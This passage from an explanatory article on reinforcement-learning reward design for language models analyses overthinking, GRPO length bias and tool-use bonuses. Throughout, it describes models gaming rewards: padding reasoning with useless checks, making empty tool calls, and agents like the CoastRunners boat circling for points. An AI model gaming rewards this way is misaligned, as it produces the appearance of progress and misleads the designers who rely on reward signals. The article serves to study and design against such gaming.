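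Suppose a model will give a wrong answer whether it stops now or continues. If stopping produces a 100-token response and continuing produces a 1,000-token one, training discourages the decision to stop ten times as strongly as the decision to continue. For correct responses, training instead encourages the tokens in short responses more strongly. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a related training method likewise produced longer responses when it used both correct and wrong examples than when it used only correct ones.

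Some implementations of PPO have the same problem as GRPO. PPO's formula doesn't divide by response length, but Liu and colleagues examined five open-source implementations and found that all of them do. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where blocks of text have a fixed length, so dividing by it treats them all alike.

Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), a corrected version of GRPO, divides by the same constant for every response. It also stops dividing by the standard deviation, because doing so gives extra weight to problems that the model almost always or almost never solves. When Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, was trained using GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, its responses kept getting longer even when the reward was improving more slowly. Dr. GRPO curbed this growth and made wrong responses on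 the test problems substantially shorter, without harming accuracy.

### How much of the growth this explains

The issue attracted attention because of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. Its responses grew steadily longer during training, which many researchers took as a sign that it was learning to reflect. Liu and colleagues argue that length normalisation may have contributed to this growth. But in their experiment, responses also got longer as rewards rose under Dr. GRPO, so length normalisation can't explain all of the growth. They don't estimate how much it contributed, and their model was too small to settle the question for DeepSeek's much larger one.

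Length normalisation also doesn't easily explain useless checks in correct responses, because it favours shorter correct responses. It could still contribute indirectly, because a model often doesn't know whether its answer is correct. If the model learns to keep going when it is wrong, it may do the same when it is right. Wei and colleagues' explanation applies directly to correct responses, so the two accounts may describe different parts of the same growth in length.

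Some of the reflection was there before reinforcement learning. When Liu and colleagues gave 500 maths problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, it already wrote phrases such as "wait" and "Aha". R1-Zero reflected more often, but more reflection didn't necessarily mean higher accuracy.

GRPO doesn't always make responses longer. When Wei and colleagues applied it to three Qwen3 models that already produced long reasoning, that reasoning became 2 to 9 per cent shorter on average. The bias may also affect accuracy less than length. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compares the effects of training on correct and wrong responses, and finds the same pattern in accuracy with and without the bias.

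### How often checking changes anything

In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied four reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, QwQ-32B, gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The models solved problems from MATH-500 and three competitions, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, and GPT-5 labelled each step of their reasoning. Steps in which a model reflected on its own reasoning often made up a third or more of the total. Reflection was most common on MATH-500, although its problems are easier than those from AIME.

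About 85 to 95 per cent of the rechecks confirmed an earlier result without changing anything. This figure depends on GPT-5's judgement and probably on the sample. In the researchers' sample of 10,000 rechecks on older competition problems, GPT-5 labelled only about 70 per cent unnecessary.

A check that changes nothing may still be worthwhile, since the model can't know the result in advance. To test whether rechecks helped, the researchers inserted a sentence telling the model to move on whenever it began one. Responses became 11 to 13 per cent shorter, but average accuracy across five maths tests fell by 1.4 points for Qwen3-8B, 1.7 for QwQ-32B and 2.5 for the DeepSeek model, so some of the checks were useful.

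They also tried suppressing a recheck only if at least about 80 per cent of the most similar past rechecks had been unnecessary. This shortened responses by 8 to 9 per cent and changed accuracy by +0.5, +0.6 and −0.9 points respectively. This suggests that much of the checking can be removed with little loss of accuracy, provided the program chooses the right checks to suppress.

### How much of a response is redundant

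Zhai and colleagues estimate much more waste. They cut off correct responses after each step, made the model answer immediately, and looked for the earliest cut that still gave a correct answer. They counted all later steps as redundant.

DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking were tested on 60 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K and 150 problems from MATH-500. The average share of redundant steps ranged from 61 per cent for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH-500 to 93 per cent for QwQ-32B on GSM8K. In six of the eight combinations of model and test, at least half of the correct responses needed only their first step.

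These high figures are hard to interpret as needless checking, because a model that can answer correctly after one step may have been able to solve the problem with almost no written reasoning, or may have guessed. The remaining steps could include the whole derivation as well as any checks. The result also depends heavily on which model completes the solution. When GPT-4o mini had to answer from the same partial responses, the share of redundant steps fell to between 31 and 60 per cent. For Qwen3 on MATH-500, it fell from 91 to 31 per cent.

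The models also needed more reasoning for harder problems. DeepSeek-R1 needed an average of 1.6 steps on the easiest MATH-500 problems and 19 on the hardest, while the redundant share of its reasoning fell from 72 to 59 per cent. Much of the reasoning was still redundant on the hardest problems, but cutting every response to one or two steps would lose many correct answers.

### Wrong answers and repeated calculations

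In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared correct and wrong responses of similar length, because longer responses contain more of almost everything. They had Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-4B, a reasoning model with 4 billion parameters, attempt each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems 32 times, and sorted the 960 responses into five groups by length.

A program counted numbers that the model had used in calculations at least three times, as a sign that it was repeating work. Among the shortest responses, wrong ones had 14.6 such repetitions per 100 words and correct ones had 4.9. In the next-shortest group, the figures were 9.9 and 5.2. Wrong responses had a higher rate in every length group except the longest. But expressions of doubt such as "wait" or "not sure" were about equally common in correct and wrong responses, at 0.5 per 100 words.

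Wrong responses seem to contain more repeated calculation than correct ones of the same length, but not more of every kind of reflection. The comparison doesn't fully control for difficulty. Wrong responses presumably come more often from hard problems, which may require using the same numbers more often. Counting repeated numbers also doesn't distinguish redoing a calculation from using its result in a new one.

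This doesn't contradict Wei and colleagues' finding that correct responses repeat their final answer more often. They counted repetitions of the final answer in responses to the same problem, whereas Lee and colleagues counted any repeated number across different problems. A model can repeat itself without making progress before it finds an answer, then keep confirming it.

### Giving credit by segment

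If training reinforces useless checks because it gives every part of a response the same credit, it could credit the parts separately. Lee and colleagues' method, DASH, divides a response wherever the model commits to an answer, for example by writing "the answer is 12". A program compares each answer with the known one. Segments that lead to a correct answer get positive credit, and those that lead to a wrong one get negative credit.

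When a model finds the correct answer but keeps reasoning and switches to a wrong one, GRPO makes the whole response less likely, including the reasoning that found the correct answer. DASH gives that reasoning slightly positive credit and penalises the later switch, more heavily the longer the model continues.

DASH could easily have created a new per-occurrence bonus. If every segment that ended in a correct answer got full credit, a model could be rewarded for confirming the same answer repeatedly. Lee and colleagues therefore reduce the credit for each additional consecutive confirmation. The credit never quite reaches zero, so a small incentive for needless confirmation remains.

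They trained the Nemotron model on 16,500 maths problems and tested it on four sets of hard problems.

| Training method | Average accuracy | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.7% | 60.5% | 46.1% |
| GRPO | 57.0% | 61.8% | 45.4% |
| GRPO with a bonus for short correct responses | 56.9% | 58.5% | 45.9% |
| GRPO with DASH | 57.5% | 62.1% | 47.2% |
| Dr. GRPO | 58.1% | 62.2% | 50.3% |
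| Dr. GRPO with DASH | 59.5% | 65.3% | 47.5% |

DASH added 0.5 points to GRPO and 1.3 to Dr. GRPO on average, but Dr. GRPO did better without it on AIME 2025. On two other models, GRPO with DASH beat plain GRPO by 1.5 and 4.1 points. Lee and colleagues don't report how much results vary between repeated training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

DASH improved accuracy over Dr. GRPO alone but hardly changed the length of responses. The model reasoned differently, switching approaches less often (1.07 times per response, down from 1.80) and pointing out contradictions in its own reasoning slightly more often.

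### Cutting the text after the answer

Wei and colleagues' fix shortens responses. During training, their program takes a response that reached a correct answer and looks for a point where the model can stop and still give that answer. It removes the reasoning after this point and has the model write a new conclusion. The shortened response gets a score of 1, a correct original gets 0 and a wrong response gets −1. The program doesn't penalise the part that the original shares with the shortened version, so the model can learn to stop earlier without unlearning how to solve the problem.

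They compared this method with plain GRPO and with GRPO plus a length penalty. The table gives average accuracy on five maths, science and programming tests, then reasoning length as a percentage of the original model's.

| Model | Original | GRPO | GRPO with length penalty | Shortened responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 71.8%; 100 | 71.5%; 96 | 70.5%; 98 | 72.3%; 72 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.6%; 100 | 63.2%; 98 | 62.6%; 96 | 63.9%; 78 |
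| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 80.8%; 100 | 78.7%; 91 | 79.1%; 94 | 79.8%; 75 |

Shortening the responses removed 22 to 28 per cent of the reasoning, mostly from after the first correct answer. Accuracy stayed about the same for the two smaller models and fell by one point for the largest, a smaller drop than with either of the other methods. This supports the explanation based on whole-response credit but isn't a clean test, because the new scores also directly reward stopping early.

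Both repairs rely on a program to check when the model has reached a correct answer, so they would be harder to apply to an essay or open-ended advice.

### Length penalties

A simpler repair is to penalise every token. Zhai and colleagues recommend subtracting λT from the reward, where T is the number of tokens in the response and λ (lambda) is the penalty per token. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and λ is 0.0001, a check of 200 tokens lowers the reward by 0.02, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than two percentage points.

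This removes the incentive for checks with tiny benefits. But like the per-step penalties discussed earlier, it penalizes a useless check as much as a necessary step of the same length, so the right penalty size is hard to find.

The penalties in these studies did little for length or accuracy. With Wei and colleagues' penalty, reasoning was only 2 to 6 per cent shorter than the original models', and average accuracy fell by 1.0 to 1.6 points. With Lee and colleagues' bonus for short correct responses, average accuracy was almost the same as with plain GRPO, although accuracy was 3.3 points lower on AIME 2024 and 3.3 points higher on another test. Each study tried only one penalty, so others might work better.

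Zhai and colleagues also suggest rewarding each verified step of progress. This would bring back the problem of summed step scores unless the program could detect real progress and reward each piece only once.

### When longer reasoning is better

Longer reasoning often improves answers. In Wei and colleagues' first experiment, accuracy rose along with checking, and some of the extra checks came before the model had found the correct answer. Under Dr. GRPO, which removes the length bias, responses still grew longer as rewards rose. Long and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a program stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer. Responses became 30 per cent shorter, but accuracy fell by 3.8 points.

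Comparing accuracy across responses of different lengths can be misleading. Zhai and colleagues sorted DeepSeek-R1's MATH-500 responses into ten groups by length. Accuracy was 80 per cent in the shortest group, 93 per cent in the third and fourth, and only 44 per cent in the longest. But hard problems tend to produce both long responses and wrong answers, and some long responses may have been wrong because they hit the 8,192-token limit. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking's accuracy was still 84 per cent in the longest group.

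A long response is therefore weak evidence of overthinking. Better evidence is that the model answers problems of the same difficulty equally well when it stops earlier.

### Telling the causes apart

The most direct test of whether a bonus causes overthinking is to retrain the model without it, from the same starting point and with the same problems and settings. If the useless steps mostly disappear, the bonus was probably responsible, but if they remain, something else is causing them. The test requires several runs because training results vary by chance.

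Removing the bonus and continuing to train the same model would be a poor test. If its padded responses are all correct, they all have an advantage of zero under GRPO, so the model may keep padding as the bonus taught it to.

Varying the size of the bonus can provide further evidence of whether it causes the padding. If it does, a larger bonus should generally produce more padding, as faster-growing needs produced more farming in DoorKey. The type of padding is also evidence, because a bonus for writing "wait" should increase the use of that word more than other forms of checking.

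Another test takes less compute because it requires no training. A researcher can cut responses after the first correct answer, add a short conclusion and calculate the reward for both versions. The rewards should be equal if only correctness counts, so a higher reward for the longer version means that the reward favours padding. The researcher should also compare the credit that training gives to stopping and continuing, because under the Delta rule an extra step can get more credit even when the total reward stays the same.

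To test whether length normalisation contributes to overthinking, a researcher can keep the reward the same and replace GRPO's division by response length with division by a constant. If this mainly shortens wrong responses, normalisation was probably part of the cause. If useless checks persist in correct responses, that would suggest whole-response credit or a habit from earlier training. Measuring how often the model checked its answers before reinforcement learning would help distinguish between these two causes.

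A bonus and length normalisation can also act together. Training the model with both, with each alone, and with neither would show how much each contributes and whether they reinforce each other.

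## One checking task under different ways of paying

In each of the eight cases below, an agent earned reward for behaviour that often helps with its task. The cases differ in whether the agent could collect that reward without limit and in how much it lost by finishing.

| Agent | What earned reward | Repeatable without limit? | What ending cost the agent | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
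| Bicycle | Each metre towards the goal, with no penalty for riding away | Yes | All later bonuses | Circled near the start |
| CoastRunners boat | Each target hit | Yes, because targets reappeared | All later hits | Circled in a lagoon and never finished |
| Maze robot with human trainers | Each move the trainer liked | Yes | All later praise | Often failed to reach the water when it valued future praise highly |
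| Simulated humanoid | Each step without a fall | Up to 1,000 steps | The bonus for the remaining steps | Stood still |
| Imitating robot arm | Every action, with more for resembling the expert | Up to the time limit | Reward for the remaining steps | Failed to learn to finish quickly |
| Maths model | Every reasoning step, according to its score | Up to the length limit | Scores for further steps | Wrote long runs of empty steps |
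| Judge of responses | The share of a human reviewer's points that it also made | No, the share can't exceed 1 | The chance of another match | Made too many criticisms |
| GPT-5.1 | Superficial use of the web tool | Unknown | Unknown | Used the browser as a calculator |

The judge's reward had an upper limit, but an extra criticism might match another point made by a human and could never lower the reward. The lack of a penalty for extra criticisms was enough to cause padding.

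For the bicycle, the boat and the humanoid, the flaw was in a rule that people had written. A programmer can tell from reading such a rule that it favours circling or standing still. The maths model and the judge got their rewards from other trained models, whose mistakes are harder to foresee. The robot arm's reward also came from a trained model, but the flaw was in the formula, which never gave a negative reward. The maze robot's problem came from its trainers' habit of praising good moves.

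Credit assignment can cause trouble even when the scores are right, as with Cheng and colleagues' models, which planned but never solved the task. Wei and colleagues argue that it can also encourage useless checks even when there is no bonus, a problem that redesigning a bonus can't fix.

### Six bonuses for the same checks

In this invented task, a model has an answer that is correct with probability 0.60, and it can check the answer up to 20 times before submitting. The probability rises to 0.80 after one check, 0.88 after two, 0.91 after three and 0.92 after four, and further checks don't change it. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, each check subtracts 0.05, and rewards are not discounted.

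If p is the probability of a correct answer after n checks, the expected return without a bonus is p − 0.05n. The second check is worthwhile because it raises p by 0.08, more than the 0.05 deducted for each check. The third raises p by only 0.03, so the best policy is to check twice, for an expected return of 0.78.

| Bonus | Expected return | n = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 20 | Best n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
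| None | p − 0.05n | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.72 | −0.08 | 2 |
| 0.1 per check | p + 0.1n − 0.05n | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 1.06 | 1.12 | 1.92 | 20 |
| 0.1 per check, only if the answer is correct | p(1 + 0.1n) − 0.05n | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 1.03 | 1.09 | 1.76 | 20 |
| 0.1 for each of the first three checks | p + 0.1 × min(n, 3) − 0.05n | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 0.22 | 3 |
| 0.1 for the first check only | p + 0.1 − 0.05n, if n is at least 1 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2 |
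| The rise in p | p + (p − 0.60) − 0.05n | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1.06 | 1.07 | 1.04 | 0.24 | 3 |
| The rise in p, with the potential set to zero at the end | p − 0.60 − 0.05n | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.68 | 2 |

Between 4 and 20 checks, each return changes by the same amount per check, so no number in between can beat both ends.

With a bonus of 0.1 per check, even a useless check brings a net gain of 0.05. Twenty checks earn 0.92 + 2.00 − 1.00 = 1.92. The model is correct 92 per cent of the time after twenty checks and 88 per cent after two, so a designer who looks only at accuracy will see an improvement.

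Giving the bonus only for correct answers hardly helps. When the model is right 92 per cent of the time, each check adds 0.092 on average and subtracts only 0.05. With twenty checks, the expected reward is 0.92 × 3 − 1.00 = 1.76. A useless check lowers the expected reward only when the model is right less than half the time. This conditional bonus is therefore harmful on easy problems, whereas the unconditional bonus in the earlier checking task was more dangerous on hard ones.

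With the bonus capped at three checks, the third check adds 0.03 to the chance of success and 0.10 in bonus, against a penalty of 0.05, so the model makes it. A fourth would add 0.01 to the chance of success and earn no bonus, with the same 0.05 penalty, so the model stops at three. Its return is 0.91 + 0.30 − 0.15 = 1.06.

A bonus for only the first check adds 0.1 to the total for every plan with at least one check, so it can't change which of those plans is best. The total for two checks is 0.88 + 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.88.

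The bonus for the rise in p rewards each improvement twice, once directly and once through a better chance of the outcome reward. The third check then adds 0.06, slightly more than the 0.05 deducted for each check, while the fourth adds only 0.02. Three checks earn 0.91 + 0.31 − 0.15 = 1.07. This bonus is a difference between scores, but it breaks Grześ's condition because the model keeps the final score when it submits.

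Setting the potential to zero at the end removes that score. After two checks, the model has gained 0.28 in bonuses and loses 0.88 on submission, a total of −0.60. This total is the same after any number of checks, so two checks are best again, at 0.88 − 0.10 − 0.60 = 0.18.

### Caps and one-time payments

A cap prevents endless checking, but it tends to become a target. In the invented task, with any cap of two or more checks, the agent does best by checking exactly that many times, because every rewarded check brings a net gain. A designer therefore has to know how many checks are useful, and that number may differ from one problem to the next.

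With a one-time bonus, the designer only has to know that one check is usually worth making. At worst, the model makes one pointless check, as in the earlier checking task.

*Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025) uses one-time bonuses to teach models to work with image tools. When a problem requires a tool such as "rotate" or "flip", the model gets a bonus of 1/N the first time it uses that tool correctly. N is presumably the number of required tools, which would limit these bonuses to a total of 1. The reward also includes a bonus for a correct answer that used at least one optional tool. The researchers still saw reward hacking, in which models raised their reward without solving problems more efficiently. Limiting each bonus evidently didn't ensure that the model needed the tool it used.

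Rewarding a share instead of a count also limits the total. *GRACE* (2026) rewards the fraction of reasoning steps that are faithful to a given text, as judged by another model. The model being trained could still raise this fraction by adding easy steps, as in Rahman and colleagues' experiments.

Designers can also use a ready-made step bonus. The software library described in maxent-grpo's *maxent grpo.rewards* includes a function that rewards "explicit step-by-step structure". Its short description mentions no cap, so a designer would have to read the code to see whether a tenth step still increases the reward.

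### Paying only when the answer is correct

In *DeepEyes*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads both images and text, to zoom in on parts of an image. The model could zoom up to six times per question. It received a bonus if it answered correctly and had zoomed at least once, but further zooms earned nothing more.

In the invented task, a bonus of 0.1 under this rule leaves two checks as the best choice, with a return of 0.88 × 1.1 − 0.10 = 0.87. A larger bonus can change the best choice. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the DeepEyes bonus as 1. At that size, a correct answer after a check is worth 2, so the third check again adds 0.06, more than the 0.05 deducted for it, and three checks become best.

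Zheng and colleagues compared their bonus with a bonus that didn't depend on the answer and with no bonus. The three tests below use high-resolution images in which the relevant object is often small.

| Training | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 71.2% | 68.8% | 65.3% |
| Zoom available, no bonus | 87.4% | 53.4% | 55.4% |
| Bonus for zooming, whatever the answer | 87.4% | 72.1% | 71.8% |
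| Bonus for zooming, only if the answer is correct | 90.1% | 75.1% | 72.6% |
| Text-only reasoning, no zoom | 88.5% | 75.4% | 60.8% |

Without a bonus, the model soon stopped zooming. With the unconditional bonus, it kept zooming at a low, constant rate. With the conditional bonus, it zoomed more and more at first, then became more selective after about 45 of the 80 training steps, while its accuracy stayed high. One would hope for this pattern from a bonus given only once, since a second zoom is worthwhile only if it helps with the answer.

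The condition raised accuracy by 0.8 to 3.0 percentage points. The larger gap between a bonus and no bonus is harder to interpret. On HR-Bench 4K, the model without a bonus did much worse than the original model, while a model trained to reason only in text scored 75.4 per cent. Giving up zooming therefore can't explain the whole drop, and something else probably went wrong in that run.

In a later test, Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, found much less benefit from the DeepEyes bonus. They took Mini-o3, a model that had already learned to zoom, and trained it on 1,200 questions about the position and orientation of objects in three dimensions. Before this training, it used zoom in about 20 per cent of its responses. This rose to 100 per cent with the bonus and fell to about 2 per cent without one, but final accuracy was 59.9 per cent with the bonus and 59.2 per cent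 without it. On a separate test of depth perception, the model trained with the bonus scored 74.5 per cent, below both the model trained without it (76.7) and the original Mini-o3 (77.6).

The extra zooms mostly showed the model the same things. Partway through training, the model with the bonus zoomed about three times as often per question, but the areas it chose overlapped as much as those chosen by the model without a bonus and were no more relevant to the question.

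Kim and colleagues then replaced the bonus with a reward for keeping the model's word choices varied. Accuracy rose to 62.9 per cent, although by the end the model was using the zoom tool in only about 3 per cent of its responses. With the same reward but zooming forbidden throughout, accuracy reached only 57.8 per cent. Both figures are the highest scores during training, so they may slightly overstate accuracy. The model apparently benefited from trying the tool early on, even though it rarely used it later, so a count of tool calls at the end of training would not show this benefit.

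A conditional bonus can encourage a call that makes the answer worse. Suppose the model answers correctly with probability p without the tool and q with it. With a bonus of 0.1 for a correct answer that used the tool, calling the tool earns a higher expected reward whenever 1.1q is greater than p. This holds even if the call lowers accuracy from 90 to 82 per cent, because 0.82 × 1.1 is slightly more than 0.90.

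*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) tested a bonus of exactly this size on Qwen2.5-VL. Compared with a reward for correctness alone, the bonus increased both the benefit from calls on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong and the harm from calls on questions it could already answer. The paper concludes that the bonus mainly made the model call the tool more, without clearly improving its choice of when to do so.

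### Charges for checks

A designer can also increase the penalty for each check. In the invented task, the second check gains 0.08 and the third gains 0.03, so without a bonus, two checks are best at any penalty between 0.03 and 0.08. If the model also gets a bonus of 0.1 per check, the penalty has to be between 0.13 and 0.18. Outside this range, the model checks too much or too little.

The right range for the penalty depends on the problem. Suppose each of ten checks on a harder problem raised the chance of success by 0.04. With a penalty of 0.05 per check, the model would earn the most reward by answering at once, even though doing all ten checks would make it correct 40 percentage points more often. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tries to avoid this by rewarding each reasoning step separately, so that redundant steps can be penalized without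 penalizing useful ones.

A penalty can start late so that it doesn't discourage useful work. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes a penalty that is zero until a response approaches its length limit, then grows steadily to −1 at the limit. With a limit of 100 tokens and a penalty zone of 20, a response of 90 tokens loses 0.5. This discourages responses from reaching the limit but doesn't penalize padding before the zone. If a similar penalty started after the 16th check in the invented task, each of the last four checks would add a penalty of 0.25. A model with a bonus of 0.1 per check would then check 16 times instead of 20.

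Penalising only excess tool calls can cause the opposite problem. In an early version of the training for *S1-VL* (2026), a model that answers scientific questions about images, a response with no tool calls got a perfect score for tool use. The model learned never to call a tool. In the revised reward, a response with no calls scores zero, one call gets full marks, and the score falls from the second call onwards. The model gets a separate bonus for calling a tool at least once. These changes stopped the model from avoiding tools altogether, but the reward favours one call even for questions that need none or several.

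*S1-VL* sets the same target for every question. *Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets a target for each task and reduces the reward if a small language model makes more calls than expected. This works when the training examples list the correct calls, but for an open question, a designer usually doesn't know how many searches a good answer will take.

*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) uses a language model, GPT-5 Nano, to label which tool calls to penalize. Given the question, the type of tool and the agent's input to it, GPT-5 Nano labels a call unnecessary if a competent model could have answered correctly without that tool. Unnecessary calls incur a penalty with a weight of 0.5. There is no bonus for necessary calls, so the agent can't gain reward by adding calls.

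The yes-or-no label poorly suits a check that only makes a correct answer more likely. In the invented task, the model can often answer correctly without checking, so the judge might label even the first check unnecessary. If that label carried a penalty of 0.5, the check would lower the expected return by 0.35, even though it raises accuracy from 60 to 80 per cent.

Models can also make too many tool calls when training neither rewards nor penalises the calls themselves. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B went from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of tool calls per maths problem when training rewarded only correct answers. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the same kind of reward almost eliminated tool use. A designer therefore can't assume that a model will use tools sensibly without a reward for using them.

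### Bonuses that fade out

A designer can use a bonus to start a habit and then withdraw the bonus. In the invented task, suppose the bonus per check falls gradually from 0.1 to zero. The best number of checks stays at 20 until the bonus reaches 0.05, the cost of a check. Just below that point, it drops to four. It falls to three when the bonus goes below 0.04 and to two below 0.02. So cutting the bonus by almost half may not reduce the padding at all, and a small further cut can then remove most of the incentive for it.

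Without a penalty for each check, fading the bonus wouldn't remove that padding, because 4 checks and 20 checks would both earn 0.92 once the bonus was gone. Fading a bonus works best when the habit has become useful by itself or when each repetition is penalized.

In *R1-Searcher*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) withdrew a bonus all at once. They wanted models to look up facts in Wikipedia for questions that require several pieces of information. In the first stage, with only 350 questions, a response earned 0.5 for making at least one search and 0.5 for using the correct format. Further searches added nothing, and neither did answering correctly. In the second stage, with 8,148 questions, they removed the search bonus and based the reward on how well the answer matched the known correct answer, with a penalty for a bad format.

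Without the first stage, their Llama model skipped searching and answered directly. With both stages, it answered 74.6 per cent of the questions in the HotpotQA test correctly, as graded by GPT-4o mini. The same model got 39.8 per cent right when a program gave it retrieved documents. Most of that difference may come from the second stage, so the difference doesn't measure the value of the bonus. But the model kept searching after the bonus ended, as Song and colleagues wanted.

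Another experiment gives some reason to think the remaining searches were useful. When the researchers left the hardest questions out of the second stage, their Qwen model searched less and gave slightly worse answers. A model merely repeating an old habit would probably not have adjusted its searches this way.

The first stage could still have taught the model to make pointless calls, because an irrelevant search earned the same reward as a good one. Keeping that stage short and then rewarding good answers probably limited this risk. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* follows a similar plan with image tools, rewarding tool use in the first stage and only correct answers in the second.

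Later work on the search model suggests that some of its remaining searches were unnecessary. *R1-Searcher++* (2025) adds a reward, based on comparing a group of responses, that encourages the model to rely more on its internal knowledge. The new model averaged 1.61 searches on four tests, compared with 2.30 for R1-Searcher. One measure of accuracy rose from 52.9 to 55.2 per cent, while another fell slightly on three of the four tests. The new method also changed other parts of the training, so these differences can't all be attributed to the reward.

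A bonus can also fade automatically. Kim and colleagues tested the reward from an earlier model, Pixel-Reasoner, which pays

α × max(H − u, 0)

for a response that uses the tool, where u is the share of the model's responses to that question that use it, and H is a target share. If H were 0.3 and the model used the tool in 10 per cent of its responses, the bonus would be 0.2α. At 30 per cent or more, it would be zero. A separate charge applies to each call above a fixed number. The designer doesn't need a timetable for withdrawing the bonus, but has to choose the target, and the bonus returns whenever use falls below it, even if the model has good reason to stop using the tool. Kim and colleagues found the same overall trend as with the DeepEyes bonus.

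### Paying for progress

The last two bonuses in the invented task require an estimate of p, the chance that the current answer is correct. One way to estimate p is to have the model complete the solution several times after each check, as Gao and colleagues did for reasoning steps. With their eight completions and a true chance of 0.88, the estimate would typically be off by about 0.11. The third check raises the chance by only 0.03, which is too small to detect with an error that large. Reducing the typical error to 0.01 would take more than 1,000 completions for every check.

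If the model keeps the final score, errors in the estimates can change its best policy. For example, a scoring model that wrongly raised its estimate by more than 0.05 after each useless check would make further checks worthwhile. The damage is limited because the estimate can't rise above 1, so from a start of 0.60 the bonuses can't add up to more than 0.40.

Setting the final score to zero removes even this problem, because errors in the later estimates cancel out. But this safer version may have no effect. If every response to a problem starts with the same estimate, the bonuses lower every total by the same amount, 0.60 in this task, and GRPO cancels them when it subtracts the group's average reward. The bonuses can speed up learning only if the training method also uses each one separately, for instance to credit individual checks.

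A designer who can't estimate progress may still be able to test whether the model used what it found. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) does this for agents that research questions online and sometimes acknowledge search results only superficially. Training alters the evidence an agent cites and rewards the agent for relying on evidence that supports its answer. It also rewards agreement between the answer and its citations, and without this reward, training often collapsed in its later stages. Empty searches would earn these rewards less easily than they would earn a per-call bonus. But an agent could still look up something it already knew and cite it properly, so the test doesn't show whether the search was necessary.
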